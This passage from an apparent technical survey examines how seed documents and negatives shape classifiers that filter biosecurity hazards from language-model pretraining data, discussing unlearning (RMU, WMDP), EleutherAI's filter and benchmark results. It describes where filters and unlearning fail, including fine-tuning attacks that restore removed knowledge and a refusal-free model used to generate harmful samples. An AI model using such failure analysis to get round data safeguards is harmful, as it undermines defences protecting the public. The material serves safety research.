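Harder negatives raised the score in all three comparisons, and Turki and colleagues conclude that they consistently help. But they also found that changing only the random seed for the classifier's sampling shifted the French average by 0.8 points, about as much as the harder negatives did. The threshold had a larger effect in French, where keeping 15 percent of the crawl instead of 10, still with random negatives, raised the multilingual classifier's result from 40.64 to 42.09 percent. The experiment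 is weak evidence for harder negatives and suggests that their effect on text quality is small.

Someone building a hazard classifier could not copy the method directly. A classifier that has learned to recognise virology papers will place most of them in roughly the top 0.1 percent of a web corpus, so pages from the 50th to 75th percentiles would include almost none. The useful hard negatives are at the very top of the ranking with the hazardous documents, so someone has to tell the two apart.

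*Seed-Coder* (2025), a ByteDance report on code models, describes mining with such a check. For each source of code, the team started with about 100,000 good samples as positives and used both random and hard negatives. Some hard negatives were files that a quality-scoring model had rated highly but that lacked comments or documentation. Others were files that the first-round fastText classifier had retrieved but the quality model had scored poorly. The team trained for two or three rounds, adding newly found positives each time, and used the final classifier to collect about 130 billion tokens.

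The team says hard negatives are crucial because without them the classifier could overfit to the positives and give almost everything a high score. The report has no figures for a classifier trained without them, so this claim rests on practitioners' experience.

The check depends on the judge's accuracy. In separate work on web pages about code, the Seed-Coder team found that its language-model judge gave high scores to documentation sites and online shops because of their tidy formatting, and low scores to forums that contained valuable material, so it set different thresholds for different kinds of site. If a hazard judge underrated forums in the same way, it would label some hazardous posts harmless, and the developer would train the classifier to let them through.

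Negatives can also differ in variety. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes the filter behind the Ultra-FineWeb dataset, took its English negatives from five text collections and its Chinese negatives from several more. It reports that the mixture significantly improved the classifier's performance in new domains, but gives no figure for that improvement alone. A model trained on the filtered English text averaged 45.89 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 42.28 percent for the unfiltered text. In Chinese, the averages were 35.16 and 33.18 percent. These gains come from the whole filter, including its carefully tested positives.

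Drawing negatives from varied sources should help. Mansour and Heckel showed that a classifier can recognise a single text collection by its formatting and other traces. If the negatives come from five collections, no one set of traces identifies them all, but the classifier can still use any traces found only in the positives.

The MiniCPM4 team also retrained its classifier on positives and negatives that the previous version had picked. The team checked each version by training a language model on the text it selected. Someone building a hazard classifier who skipped this outside check would teach the second classifier to repeat the first one's mistakes.

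### Harmless text that contains the alarming words

Researchers used negatives to remove a known false cue well before developers filtered for weapons knowledge. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) describes a toxicity classifier that flagged harmless comments because they named an identity group. The names of some groups appeared disproportionately in abusive comments in the training data. After the researchers added harmless text containing the same names, the classifier made fewer of these errors.

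Adding the names of identity groups to the negatives, while leaving the positives unchanged, lowered the density ratio of any comment that contained those names. The developer of a hazardous-text classifier can likewise add vaccination leaflets, news reports and textbook chapters that name dangerous pathogens to the negatives. The developer has to know which words to balance, which would be harder for the whole vocabulary of virology than it was for identity groups.

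Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, found a similar problem in unlearning. They tried to make a small language model forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. In one version of the training data, the word "Challenger" appeared only in the text to be forgotten. Five of the six unlearning methods then left the model unable to answer a puzzle about the word's letters. One of the five was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method associated with WMDP. It disrupted the model's answers whenever "Challenger" was capitalized, but not when it was in lower case.

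### Retain text in unlearning

The retain corpus plays the role of negatives in unlearning. Researchers have studied how close it should be to the target in more detail for unlearning than for hazard classifiers.

Li and colleagues used Wikitext to preserve the model's general knowledge, instead of their own biology and cybersecurity corpora, because text from the same fields could have retaught the model what they were removing. As a result, the model also lost harmless knowledge of virology. The researchers released the unused corpora in the hope that later methods could make better use of them.

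Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) tried the unused corpora in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They applied a variant of RMU to layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, first with Wikitext and then with the in-field text, and measured accuracy on the WMDP questions and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
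| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| Wikitext retained | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |
| In-field text retained | 62.6% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

With in-field text, the model kept nearly all its hazardous biology knowledge. The researchers repeated the test at every layer from 3 to 31, and the biology score stayed at 62 percent or above at 26 of the 29. It fell at the other three, but MMLU fell there too, to between 29 and 38 percent, so the procedure had damaged the whole model.

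Dang and colleagues blame overlap between the corpora. They sampled 1,000 documents from each. On average, a biology forget paper contained 20.8 percent of the single words in a retain paper and 5.5 percent of its word pairs. For cybersecurity, the figures were 27.5 and 12.3 percent.

These figures are hard to interpret. The overlap formula counts every word, including "the" and "of", which any two English papers share, and the paper gives no figure for Wikitext as a comparison. The cybersecurity corpora overlapped more than the biology corpora, yet the cybersecurity score fell further at layer 7. The experiments with in-field text also kept the settings used for Wikitext, including a very heavy weight on retention, so other settings might have worked better.

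Distant retain text can also lower accuracy on subjects that were not meant to be removed. In another test, Dang and colleagues removed economics, law and physics from the model, using Wikitext as the retain text. At layer 7, accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects fell from 58.9 to 39.4 percent.

Peleg and colleagues measured how the damage varies with distance by sorting retain questions into 16 tiers. Tier 0, the closest, covered other facts about the Challenger shuttle, the next tiers covered similar subjects such as the Columbia disaster, and the most distant ones covered other accidents and space missions. Training with retain questions from tiers 1 to 5 did not protect tier 0, where accuracy fell from 44 percent to 16 percent or less under all six methods, and to zero under four of them. Accuracy on tiers 6 to 15 fell from 47.6 percent to between 18.8 and 44.8 percent.

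They then trained on a fuller set that included tier 0, more distant tiers, and harmless questions that shared words or sentence patterns with the target. Average accuracy on the retain questions rose for five of the six methods, in one case from 23.8 to 45.2 percent. The original model scored 51.1 percent. Forgetting also improved for every method except RMU, which still left every fact recoverable by some phrasing of the question. The retain questions may not explain the better forgetting, because the fuller set also added new kinds of questions about the facts to be forgotten.

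Other recent work on unlearning supports the finding about distance. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that performance degrades most on the retain examples whose internal representations are closest to those of the forget set, so its method samples these examples more often. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) found that a small retain set works best when it consists of the examples most easily confused with the forget set. Examples typical of the whole retain corpus may protect general ability but do not necessarily help near the boundary.

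General tests can miss this damage. *RA²* (2026) reports that some methods for removing WMDP knowledge preserve a model's MMLU score, yet the model fails the same harmless questions when the prompt also mentions something from the removed field. Similarly, a hazard filter might flag almost no random web pages and still remove most of virology.

### Why near text helps a classifier and can hinder unlearning

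The WMDP results might seem to be a reason to avoid negatives from the same field. The mathematics of RMU suggests otherwise. RMU adjusts the model to minimise

‖m(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖m(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is forget text, x_r is retain text, h is the original model's internal activations, and m is the adjusted model's. The first term pushes the adjusted model's activations for forget text towards a random vector, cu. The second term, weighted by α, keeps its activations for retain text close to the original model's.

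Suppose the same passage of background biology appears in both corpora. A single value of m then has to serve both terms, and the loss is smallest at

m = (cu + αh) / (1 + α)

Dang and colleagues set α to 1,200, so the activations would move only 1/1,201 of the way to the random vector. The method would leave the passage almost unchanged, along with any hazardous knowledge that the model represents in the same way. With Wikitext, the two corpora overlap much less, so the first term disrupts the model's representations of virology in general, including harmless virology.

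For a classifier, the same conflict produces the right result. A passage that is equally common among positives and negatives has a density ratio of 1, so it doesn't affect the score. The classifier should learn to treat background biology this way, and it can do so without erasing anything.

The calculation assumes that the model represents the forget and retain passages identically. When a method can distinguish them, retain text close to the target marks where the forgetting should end. This may be why such text helped Peleg and colleagues, who used retain questions close to the target but separated the two sets fact by fact. The WMDP developers, by contrast, took all their papers from one database and separated them largely by keyword.

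### The cost of near negatives

People disagree most about the labels of documents closest to the boundary. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a classifier that screens requests for protein designs. Its training set had 300 requests for toxins and 300 for harmless proteins, all based on entries in the same protein database. The classifier caught 624 of 631 new toxin requests and wrongly flagged 3 of 300 harmless ones. All seven toxin requests it missed were for proteins that the database lists as toxins but that scientists routinely study for medicine, agriculture or basic biochemistry.

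Any threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 gave almost the same results, which means that few requests scored in that range. This suggests the harmless requests were mostly easy negatives, even though they came from the same source as the positives. Harmless requests about the disputed proteins would have been harder negatives, but the developers would first have had to decide which of those requests were harmless. The paper argues that no classifier that reads only the text of a request can avoid this problem.

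Rathi and Radford also consider dual-use information hard to filter correctly, because a developer cares more about what a model does for its users than about what it knows. They point out that a developer could train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, while an attacker would find this expensive. This gives some reason to remove disputed documents, at least for a developer who keeps control of the model.

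Near negatives are also more likely to include hidden positives. In the previous section's invented corpus, about 1.5 documents in 100,000 are hazardous overall, compared with one in 200 among virology papers. Unchecked virology negatives would contain over 300 times as many hazardous documents as an equal number of random ones. Mining negatives without checking them is much worse. In the first section's example, a filter flagged 5,000 documents, of which 800 were hazardous. If the developer used all 5,000 as negatives, 16 percent would be hidden positives, and by the contamination formula given earlier, no document could score above 0.86.

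That formula assumes random errors, but reviewers tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose they consider a certain laboratory method harmless, so it appears in 20 percent of the negatives but only 2 percent of the positives. If the features are independent, mentioning the method multiplies a document's density ratio by 0.1. In the example with virology negatives, hazardous detail multiplied the ratio by 12. A document with both has a ratio of 1.2, which lowers its score from 0.92 to 0.55. The method is useful evidence if the reviewers were right about it, but if they were wrong, the classifier has learned to pass a whole category of hazardous text.

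A developer could leave disputed documents out of both seed sets. *DETER* separates two similar decisions, using one threshold to remove medical documents from pretraining and another to choose documents to train the model against. A document can be worth removing without being a good training example. But if the developer omits every disputed document, the seeds provide no information about where the boundary should run among those documents.

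### The gap left by keyword exclusion

The WMDP biology retain corpus has a large gap of this kind, because Li and colleagues used keywords to exclude the benchmark's topics. This was sensible for unlearning, and no expert had to read thousands of papers. But it also removed many of the harmless papers that would be the best negatives for a classifier.

Suppose that every positive mentions the excluded topics at least 20 times and no negative mentions them. A classifier that flags documents with two or more mentions fits the seeds perfectly, and so does one that requires 19. Whether an immunology paper with five mentions is flagged could then depend on details of the training algorithm that have nothing to do with hazard.

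Keyword exclusion raises the scores of harmless papers with many keyword mentions, because the keywords then appear only in the hazardous training documents. In the earlier invented example, 10 percent of general biology papers used virus vocabulary, so using it multiplied a document's ratio by 9.5. Suppose keyword exclusion removes all those papers, leaving 66,360 negatives, the size of the WMDP corpus. To avoid dividing by zero, a naive Bayes model commonly adds one imaginary document with the feature and one without. Virus vocabulary then multiplies the ratio by about 63,000. The scores of the routine virology paper and the pandemic news story both rise from 0.79 to above 0.9999, while the hazardous forum post, which has no virus vocabulary, scores 0.75.

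A specialist could fill part of the gap in about 83 hours by reading 5,000 of the excluded papers at one a minute. If one in 200 were hazardous, the developer would gain about 4,975 hard negatives and 25 new positives. A minute would be too short for the disputed papers, but a specialist could probably judge most of the excluded papers easily, even if they are hard for the classifier.

### Mixing near and distant negatives

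Negatives from the same field as the hazardous text give the classifier almost no information about unrelated text, such as recipes or football reports, so developers often combine sources. Seed-Coder mixed random and hard negatives, and EleutherAI combined general biology papers with general text to reduce false positives. Whether a mixture works depends partly on the kind of classifier.

Suppose half the negatives are random web pages and half are ordinary virology papers, with the same invented figures as before. The table gives the scores of an ideal classifier and of a naive Bayes model, which averages each feature over all the negatives.

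| Document | Ideal classifier | Naive Bayes model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous forum post | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Routine virology paper | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Pandemic news story | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Recipe | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The ideal classifier ranks the post first and gives the recipe a score near zero, compared with 0.30 if the negatives were virology alone. The naive Bayes model ranks the harmless paper first. About half the pooled negatives have virus vocabulary and about half have journal style, so the model still counts both features as evidence of hazard. The post has neither, which divides its ratio by about 250. The ideal classifier avoids this error because it accounts for the two features usually occurring together among the negatives.

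A fastText classifier scores words almost independently, so it may benefit less from a mixture of negatives than an encoder, which can learn how features combine. Another option is to train two classifiers. The first, trained against random web pages, gave the paper 0.998, the post 0.39 and the news story 0.28. A threshold of 0.3 would send only the paper and the post to the second classifier, trained against ordinary virology papers, which gave the paper 0.30 and the post 0.92. A final threshold of 0.5 would then remove the post and keep the paper. The first threshold has to be low because any hazardous document that scores below it stays in the corpus.

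## An open biosecurity filter traced from its seeds to its errors

EleutherAI built the best-documented publicly available hazard filter in 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers started from the WMDP biology papers and published their seed counts, prompts, threshold, samples of removed text and trained models. Readers can use these to work out which of the filter's mistakes probably came from the seeds and which from the threshold.

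The language models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained in two stages. The main stage used about 500 billion tokens of web text. The final stage, called annealing, used another 50 billion, half from the web and half from academic papers, Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites and practice tasks. The researchers could filter each stage differently.

### The keyword stage

The filter begins with a list of 6,178 terms. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, searched the 15,231 positive papers in the training portion of the seeds for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The prompt included an instruction to skip words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common. In a second pass, Llama classified each term, on its own, as relevant or not relevant to biological risk.

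The researchers also required that at least 40 percent of a term's occurrences across the positive and general biology papers come from the positives. The general biology papers outnumber the positives by nearly four to one, so a term could pass by being only about 2.6 times as common, per paper, among the positives. This low threshold measures a term's association with a collection of papers, not its hazard. A published sample of 100 terms includes many routine laboratory materials and parts of the immune system.

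Any document with two or more listed terms goes to the classifier. The strictest version of the filter has no classifier and removes all of these documents. Looking up words takes very little computing power, so the list can screen the whole corpus.

The list also limits what the classifier can catch. The hazardous forum post in the earlier examples has no virus vocabulary. If it contains fewer than two listed terms, it stays in the corpus, even if the classifier would have given it a high score.

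### Three remedies for a seed set made of papers

The classifier is a ModernBERT-large encoder trained on 198,184 documents. The researchers trained all of its parameters, unlike Rathi and Radford, who trained only a linear layer. The researchers expected a classifier trained on papers alone to struggle with other kinds of text, so they added three kinds of seed.

**Rewritten papers.** A Llama model rewrote every positive paper and a sample of the general biology papers as a lecture, an exam and an article. The lecture and article prompts included an instruction to keep all technical terms and figures. The researchers kept all versions of a paper in the same data split, so they never tested the classifier on a rewrite of a paper from its training set. The rewrites give the classifier positives in new formats, but their vocabulary is much the same as that of the papers, so they are still unlike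 a casual forum post.

The researchers added negative examples from other fields, using text on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law that the WMDP project had collected for unlearning experiments. They do not count these documents separately, but the collected negatives total 74,016 before any rewriting. That is 7,656 more than the number of general biology papers in WMDP, so apparently at least that many come from other fields. WMDP had gathered the cybersecurity documents to represent dangerous knowledge, but the researchers label them "harmless". This suits a filter for biology alone, but a developer who wanted one classifier for both hazards would have to relabel them.

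Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 pages from the web corpus. The researchers had tuned its prompt to do well on the validation seeds, so its labels extend the concept of hazard in WMDP to web text. All the pages had already triggered the keyword list, so the harmless ones are hard negatives, much like those a first-round classifier would find.

The whole filter took only 0.83 percent of the computation needed to train one of the language models. Running the rewrites and labels through Llama took about two thirds of that, or roughly 0.6 percent of the training computation.

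### Origin still predicts the label

The added seeds made the training set more varied, but a document's label was still linked to its source. The counts below are for the training portion.

| Origin | Positives | Negatives | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers and other collected text | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Text rewritten by Llama | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
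| All | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

A classifier that could recognise only a document's origin would label 80 percent of these documents correctly by flagging every rewritten text and nothing else, compared with 66 percent for a classifier that flagged nothing. Being a rewritten text multiplies a document's density ratio by 4.8, and being a web page multiplies it by 0.24.

The imbalance comes from the rewriting. Llama produced three new versions of every positive but only about one for every three negatives. If it had also rewritten every negative three times, 21 percent of the rewritten texts would have been positive, the same share as in the originals. Assuming each rewrite takes the same compute, that would have raised the filter's compute from 0.83 to about 1.7 percent of the compute used to train the model. Dropping most of the rewritten positives instead would have required no extra compute,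 but would have left far fewer positives in the new formats.

Whether the classifier uses this cue is unknown. The counts show only that the cue is available to learn, and Ravuru and Srivastava found that classifiers don't use some available patterns. But the cue is probably easy to detect, because the rewritten texts all share Llama's prose style, and Mansour and Heckel's classifiers could tell one model's writing from another's with high accuracy. A classifier that had learned the cue would score model-written text too high and ordinary web pages too low.

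For web pages, at least, the filter's figures offer some evidence against a large effect. Llama labelled 11.4 percent of its sample positive, and the sample came from the 8.42 percent of pretraining documents that triggered the keyword list. If the sample was random, running Llama on all of those documents would have labelled about 0.96 percent of the corpus positive. In a version of the filter with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed 0.94 percent. It therefore flagged about as many web pages as Llama would have, though not necessarily the same ones.

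### A recall test that the web pages could not fail

EleutherAI reports the precision and recall of the keyword stage on two test sets. The first contains the papers, their rewrites and the text from other fields, and the second adds web pages labelled by Llama.

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Without web pages | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| With web pages | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The researchers conclude that the filter probably catches the vast majority of positives. The web pages add no support for this, because the researchers picked only pages that the keyword list had flagged. The test therefore excluded any page that had hazardous knowledge but none of the listed terms.

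The seed counts confirm it. The set without web pages has 9,782 positives, so a recall of 98.02 percent means that the list flagged about 9,588 of them. At a precision of 58.28 percent, it also flagged about 6,864 negatives. Now add the 1,027 positive and 6,637 negative web pages in the test portion, and assume that the list flagged every one:

precision = (9,588 + 1,027) / (9,588 + 1,027 + 6,864 + 6,637) = 44.02%

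recall = (9,588 + 1,027) / (9,782 + 1,027) = 98.21%

Both results match the published figures to two decimal places. The researchers' method of picking pages guaranteed that recall would stay high, and how far precision fell depends on how many pages they added.

The 98 percent recall on papers is also weaker evidence than it looks. The terms came from other papers in the same collection, and the prompts for lectures and articles told Llama to preserve technical terms. Length also raises recall, because two listed terms are much more likely to appear in a full paper than in an abstract. The WMDP positives average about 6,200 tokens, judging by the size of the corpus, while the academic texts in the final training stage average fewer than 400.

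Llama's labels give a better estimate of the keyword list's precision on the real corpus than either test set does. They suggest that only about 11 percent of the web pages the list flagged are positives. The list flagged about 34.5 million pretraining documents, so a filter that used keywords alone would have removed roughly 30 million that Llama labeled harmless.

The paper gives no precision or recall for the ModernBERT classifier, even on held-back seeds. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of either stage on the real training corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult. They argue that recall must be high enough because the filtered models did so badly on WMDP. Those scores are reasonable evidence about knowledge that resembles the benchmark, but much weaker evidence about hazardous text unlike the papers from which both the questions and the seeds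 came.

### What a threshold of 0.0105 means

EleutherAI set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5 percent of the documents in the final training stage. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a document at the threshold has a 1 in 95 chance of being a positive. Removing one more positive there means also removing about 94 harmless documents.

The threshold score of 0.0105 corresponds to odds of 0.0106. Dividing those odds by the 0.517 positives per negative in the training set gives a density ratio of about 0.021. An ideal classifier with this threshold would remove a document even if documents like it were 48 times as common among the negatives as among the positives.

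The filter is even stricter on long documents. ModernBERT reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the researchers split longer documents into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. If 3 percent of harmless chunks scored above the threshold, independently of one another, the filter would remove about 26 percent of harmless ten-chunk documents.

In the final training stage, the keyword list flagged 9.36 percent of documents. The classifier removed 4.96 percent of all documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02 percent at the more usual threshold of 0.5. The higher threshold therefore kept about 59 percent of the documents that the lower one removed.

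### What the filter removed

The researchers printed two randomly chosen documents from each source that the classifier had removed from the final training stage.

| Source | Removed documents |
|---|---|
| Academic papers | A review of infection as a possible cause of Crohn's disease; a study of small RNA molecules in hepatitis B patients |
| Web pages | A summary of research on lung transplant rejection; a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave |
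| Wikipedia | A college basketball tournament cancelled in March 2020; an entry on combining antibiotics |
| Stack Exchange | A question about RNA sequencing data; a question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering |
| FLAN, a set of practice tasks | English-to-French translation exercises; an article about deadly viruses to be summarised |
| Camel, a set of science questions and answers | An answer on protein data in prostate cancer; an answer on making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria |

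Two documents per source are too few to estimate an error rate. The researchers call their check modest and think the filter probably has a high rate of false positives. They consider most of the Stack Exchange removals mistakes, and say that the web pages removed by mistake were often non-technical writing about the pandemic.

The basketball entry is the most obvious error, but a language model probably loses very little without it. The hepatitis study may matter more. It resembles the routine virology paper in the earlier examples. The researchers list such papers as typical removals, not errors, because a paper on a relevant subject is a positive under WMDP's labels. A developer with a narrower definition of hazard would probably count many of them as false positives.

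Most of the removed documents were academic papers. The classifier usually agreed with the keyword list on papers and web pages, but it cleared many of the Stack Exchange documents that the list had flagged. It was better at clearing programming questions flagged by mistake than at distinguishing between biology papers.

### Seeds or threshold?

The seeds plausibly explain the pandemic errors. The labelling prompt told Llama to mark borderline texts as positive and to favour a positive label for technical text about COVID. The general biology negatives did little to correct this, because the WMDP team had used keywords to exclude papers on the benchmark's topics. The classifier may therefore have learned to treat words associated with the pandemic as evidence of hazard.

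But a story about oil prices is not technical, and Llama probably labelled many similar stories harmless. The classifier could have learned from them that pandemic news is usually harmless and still removed this one. If such stories were 40 times as common among the negatives as among the positives, an ideal classifier would score them at about 0.013, just above the threshold. The same reasoning applies to the basketball entry, whose only visible connection with biology is the reason for the cancellation.

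The threshold looks like the better explanation for the programming question. The question is about protecting software from reverse engineering, which is close to the subject of the cybersecurity documents. Those were all negatives, so the seeds should have lowered its score. The exam format may have raised it, since most of the rewritten texts were positives and a third of the rewrites were exams. But the classifier cleared too many Stack Exchange documents to have learned to treat questions and answers as a strong sign of hazard.

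The researchers attribute the errors on translation exercises to a gap in the seeds, which were all in English. Because neither set of seeds included French, both densities in the ratio are close to zero and the score is almost arbitrary. An arbitrary score is much more likely to exceed a threshold of 0.0105 than one of 0.5, so the gap and the threshold probably both contributed.

Other sources have a milder version of the same gap. Llama labelled only web pages, which make up about 23 percent of the documents in the final stage. None of the labelled seeds came from Stack Exchange, FLAN or Camel, although the web corpus may contain some similar pages.

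The keyword list is partly responsible for these errors, because each document had to contain at least two listed terms to reach the classifier. The paper does not identify which terms matched, but the list has many abbreviations and codes that might match unrelated text. The paper also omits the classifier's scores for the twelve documents, so we can't tell which of them a higher threshold would have kept.

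### Effects on the trained models

EleutherAI trained a model for each combination of filters and tested it on two versions of the WMDP biology questions. One version shows the four possible answers but leaves out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The other hides the choices and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25 percent on both. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

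| Pretraining filter | Final-stage filter | WMDP, choices shown | WMDP, choices hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
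| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

With the answer choices hidden, every filter brought the model's score close to chance. With the choices shown, the filters removed only between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The researchers suspect that some of the remaining advantage comes from skill at multiple-choice tests.

Averaged over the two versions of WMDP, the filtered models all score between 29.9 and 31.0 percent, while the unfiltered model scores 39.7 percent. Adding the classifier to the keyword list therefore made almost no difference to measured hazardous knowledge, even though it spared many documents from removal.

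The researchers say they removed too much on purpose, to miss fewer hazardous documents. In EleutherAI's article on the work, they write that the keyword list removed about a tenth of the training data with little loss of general ability on most benchmarks, which persuaded them that filtering too little is the more common problem. They expect better filters to work as well while removing far less.

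The general averages partly support them. Two of the four filtered models appear to beat the unfiltered model by more than a point, but nearly all of the largest gain comes from LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. This comparison uses a LAMBADA score of 47.08 percent for the unfiltered model, but the paper reports 51.87 percent elsewhere. With the scores reported there, the best filter's gain shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.5. Filtering therefore seems to have had no clear effect on the average.

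An average can also hide a loss in one subject. The researchers checked biology separately, but only at the high-school and college levels. They left out virology and medical genetics because both overlap with WMDP, yet a filter that mistakes virology for hazard would do the most damage in those subjects. Li and colleagues' unlearning experiment with the same papers caused such a loss in virology.

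The seeds could also have distorted the measurements in another way. Most of the rewritten exams were positives, so the classifier might have removed exam-like text of every kind, leaving the filtered models with little training on multiple-choice questions. To rule this out, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on 98,764 practice questions. Both improved by about 2 points on WMDP, to 45.62 percent for the unfiltered model and 35.83 percent for the filtered one, so the gap did not close. This is good evidence that the filtered model's lower score reflected a lack of knowledge.

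The filtered model may have known less about virology in general, however. In another experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP positives with false information, then added the results to a filtered model's training data. This often raised WMDP scores instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. If so, removing harmless virology would also lower WMDP scores, so a low score would not show that the filter had found the hazardous documents.

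The filtered models held up well against fine-tuning: after 305 million tokens of training on the WMDP positives, they had improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. But no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a relevant passage in the prompt. O'Brien (2026), a lead author of the paper, worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that it was too optimistic. O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient by itself for open-weight models and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

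These results provide little evidence about the classifier's seeds. For the two filtered models that feature in most of the paper, the researchers filtered the main training stage with keywords alone, so the classifier had no part in filtering 91 percent of the models' training text. The 2026 conference version of the paper adds an experiment that tests the classifier's scores more directly, by fine-tuning models on the 80,000 removed documents with the highest scores. The models learned noticeably less of what WMDP tests from these documents than from the same amount of text from the WMDP positives.

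The researchers take this as a sign that the WMDP papers are a demanding attack. It could also mean that the classifier gives its highest scores to documents that resemble the positives without containing the same knowledge. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the questions came from the WMDP papers, which gave those papers an advantage over any other text. Fine-tuning on low-scoring documents as well would have shown whether higher-scoring documents contain more of the knowledge the filter is supposed to remove.

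EleutherAI also released a model trained with the 0.5 threshold throughout, but left it out of the comparison of filters. That filter used the same seeds and removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list removed. If the model did as badly on WMDP as the others, most of the documents that the stricter filters removed did not need to be removed. If it did much better, the stricter filters' low threshold was catching hazardous documents that the classifier had scored too low.

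## Testing and correcting what the classifier has learned

A high test score can be misleading when the test documents share the seeds' false cues. To find out what a classifier has learned, a developer needs to test it on documents where those cues suggest the wrong label.

### A better test score and a worse filter

In Anthropic's filtering experiment, the classifier with the best test score did not make the best filter. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they generated some with language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions.

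Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the written definition, scored an F1 of 0.96 on these documents, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Because of the prompted model's cost, the researchers tried it only as a second stage after the small one. They then trained language models from scratch on the filtered text. The two-stage filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it.

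The small classifier did better alone. Filtering with it at the threshold the researchers chose cut the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The researchers found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities.

Chen and colleagues suspect distribution shift, but the test documents also had a more specific weakness. Besides differing in hazard, the harmful and harmless documents answered different sets of questions and were written by different versions of the model, so a classifier could score well by recognising any of these three differences.

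A slight rise could also be due to chance, since the main results have a margin of error of 0.4 points. Another possible explanation is that the second stage let more text through. If the filter removed only documents that both classifiers flagged, adding the prompted model could raise precision but not recall.

The researchers also read samples of flagged text and found that the samples matched the definition. This is evidence of good precision, but the researchers would have had to read unflagged documents to learn anything about recall.

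### Six tests for errors that come from the seeds

The table lists six tests that a developer can run on a trained classifier. Each isolates a different kind of error and misses others.

| Test | What the developer does | What it isolates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole venues | Trains without certain journals or websites, then tests on them | Reliance on the habits of particular venues | Cues that all the venues share |
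| Rewrite the style | Changes the presentation and keeps the information | Reliance on prose style and formatting | Reliance on subject |
| Change the content | Removes the hazardous detail and keeps the rest | Response to the hazard itself | Hazards unlike the ones edited |
| Swap one seed set | Retrains with different positives or different negatives | Decisions that depend on that set | Errors that both versions cause |
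| Inspect influential words | Lists the words that change scores most | Reliance on vocabulary | Layout and combinations of words |
| Hand-label near the threshold | Has specialists read documents that barely passed or failed | Whether the threshold is in the right place | Hazardous documents with very low scores |

### Holding out whole sources

A developer can begin by measuring how well the source alone predicts the label. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) did this for detectors that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a Russian text. One baseline received only the identifier of each text's source. In the median of thirteen test splits, it ranked every machine-written text above every human one. A detector could therefore do very well on that collection without learning anything about authorship.

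If the source predicts the label well, the developer should test the classifier on sources absent from its training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *MaliciousSkillBench* on a related task, detecting malicious "skills", which are installable packages of instructions and code for AI agents. They merged 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign packages from public collections. Six of the eleven collections that supplied malicious packages supplied no usable benign ones, so a package's collection strongly predicted its label.

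The best classifier worked from weighted word counts. Wang and colleagues measured it by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for malicious and for benign packages:

| Test packages | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.932 |
| Chosen so that no malicious one shares its structure with a training package | 0.916 |
| From collections absent from training | 0.665 |

Near-copies explain little of the drop, because keeping them out of the test lowered the score by only 0.016. On new collections the classifier still caught 95.6 percent of the malicious packages, but it also flagged 62.4 percent of the benign ones, which measuring recall alone would not have shown.

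The classifier may have flagged unfamiliar packages because 77 percent of the examples were malicious. Most seeds for a hazard filter are negatives, so the filter could make the opposite mistake and let unfamiliar hazardous documents through. The news classifiers described earlier also did worse on new publishers, so this weakness is not limited to software.

A developer whose positives all come from WMDP's biology papers can't run the full test, because those papers all come from PubMed. Holding out certain journals would show whether the classifier relies on a journal's house style, but a classifier that flags anything resembling a scientific paper would still pass.

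### Changing the style or the content

Testing a classifier on two versions of a document, edited to differ in only one respect, can identify the cue behind its poor results on a new venue. The venue results alone don't identify it, because venues differ in style, subject and formatting at once.

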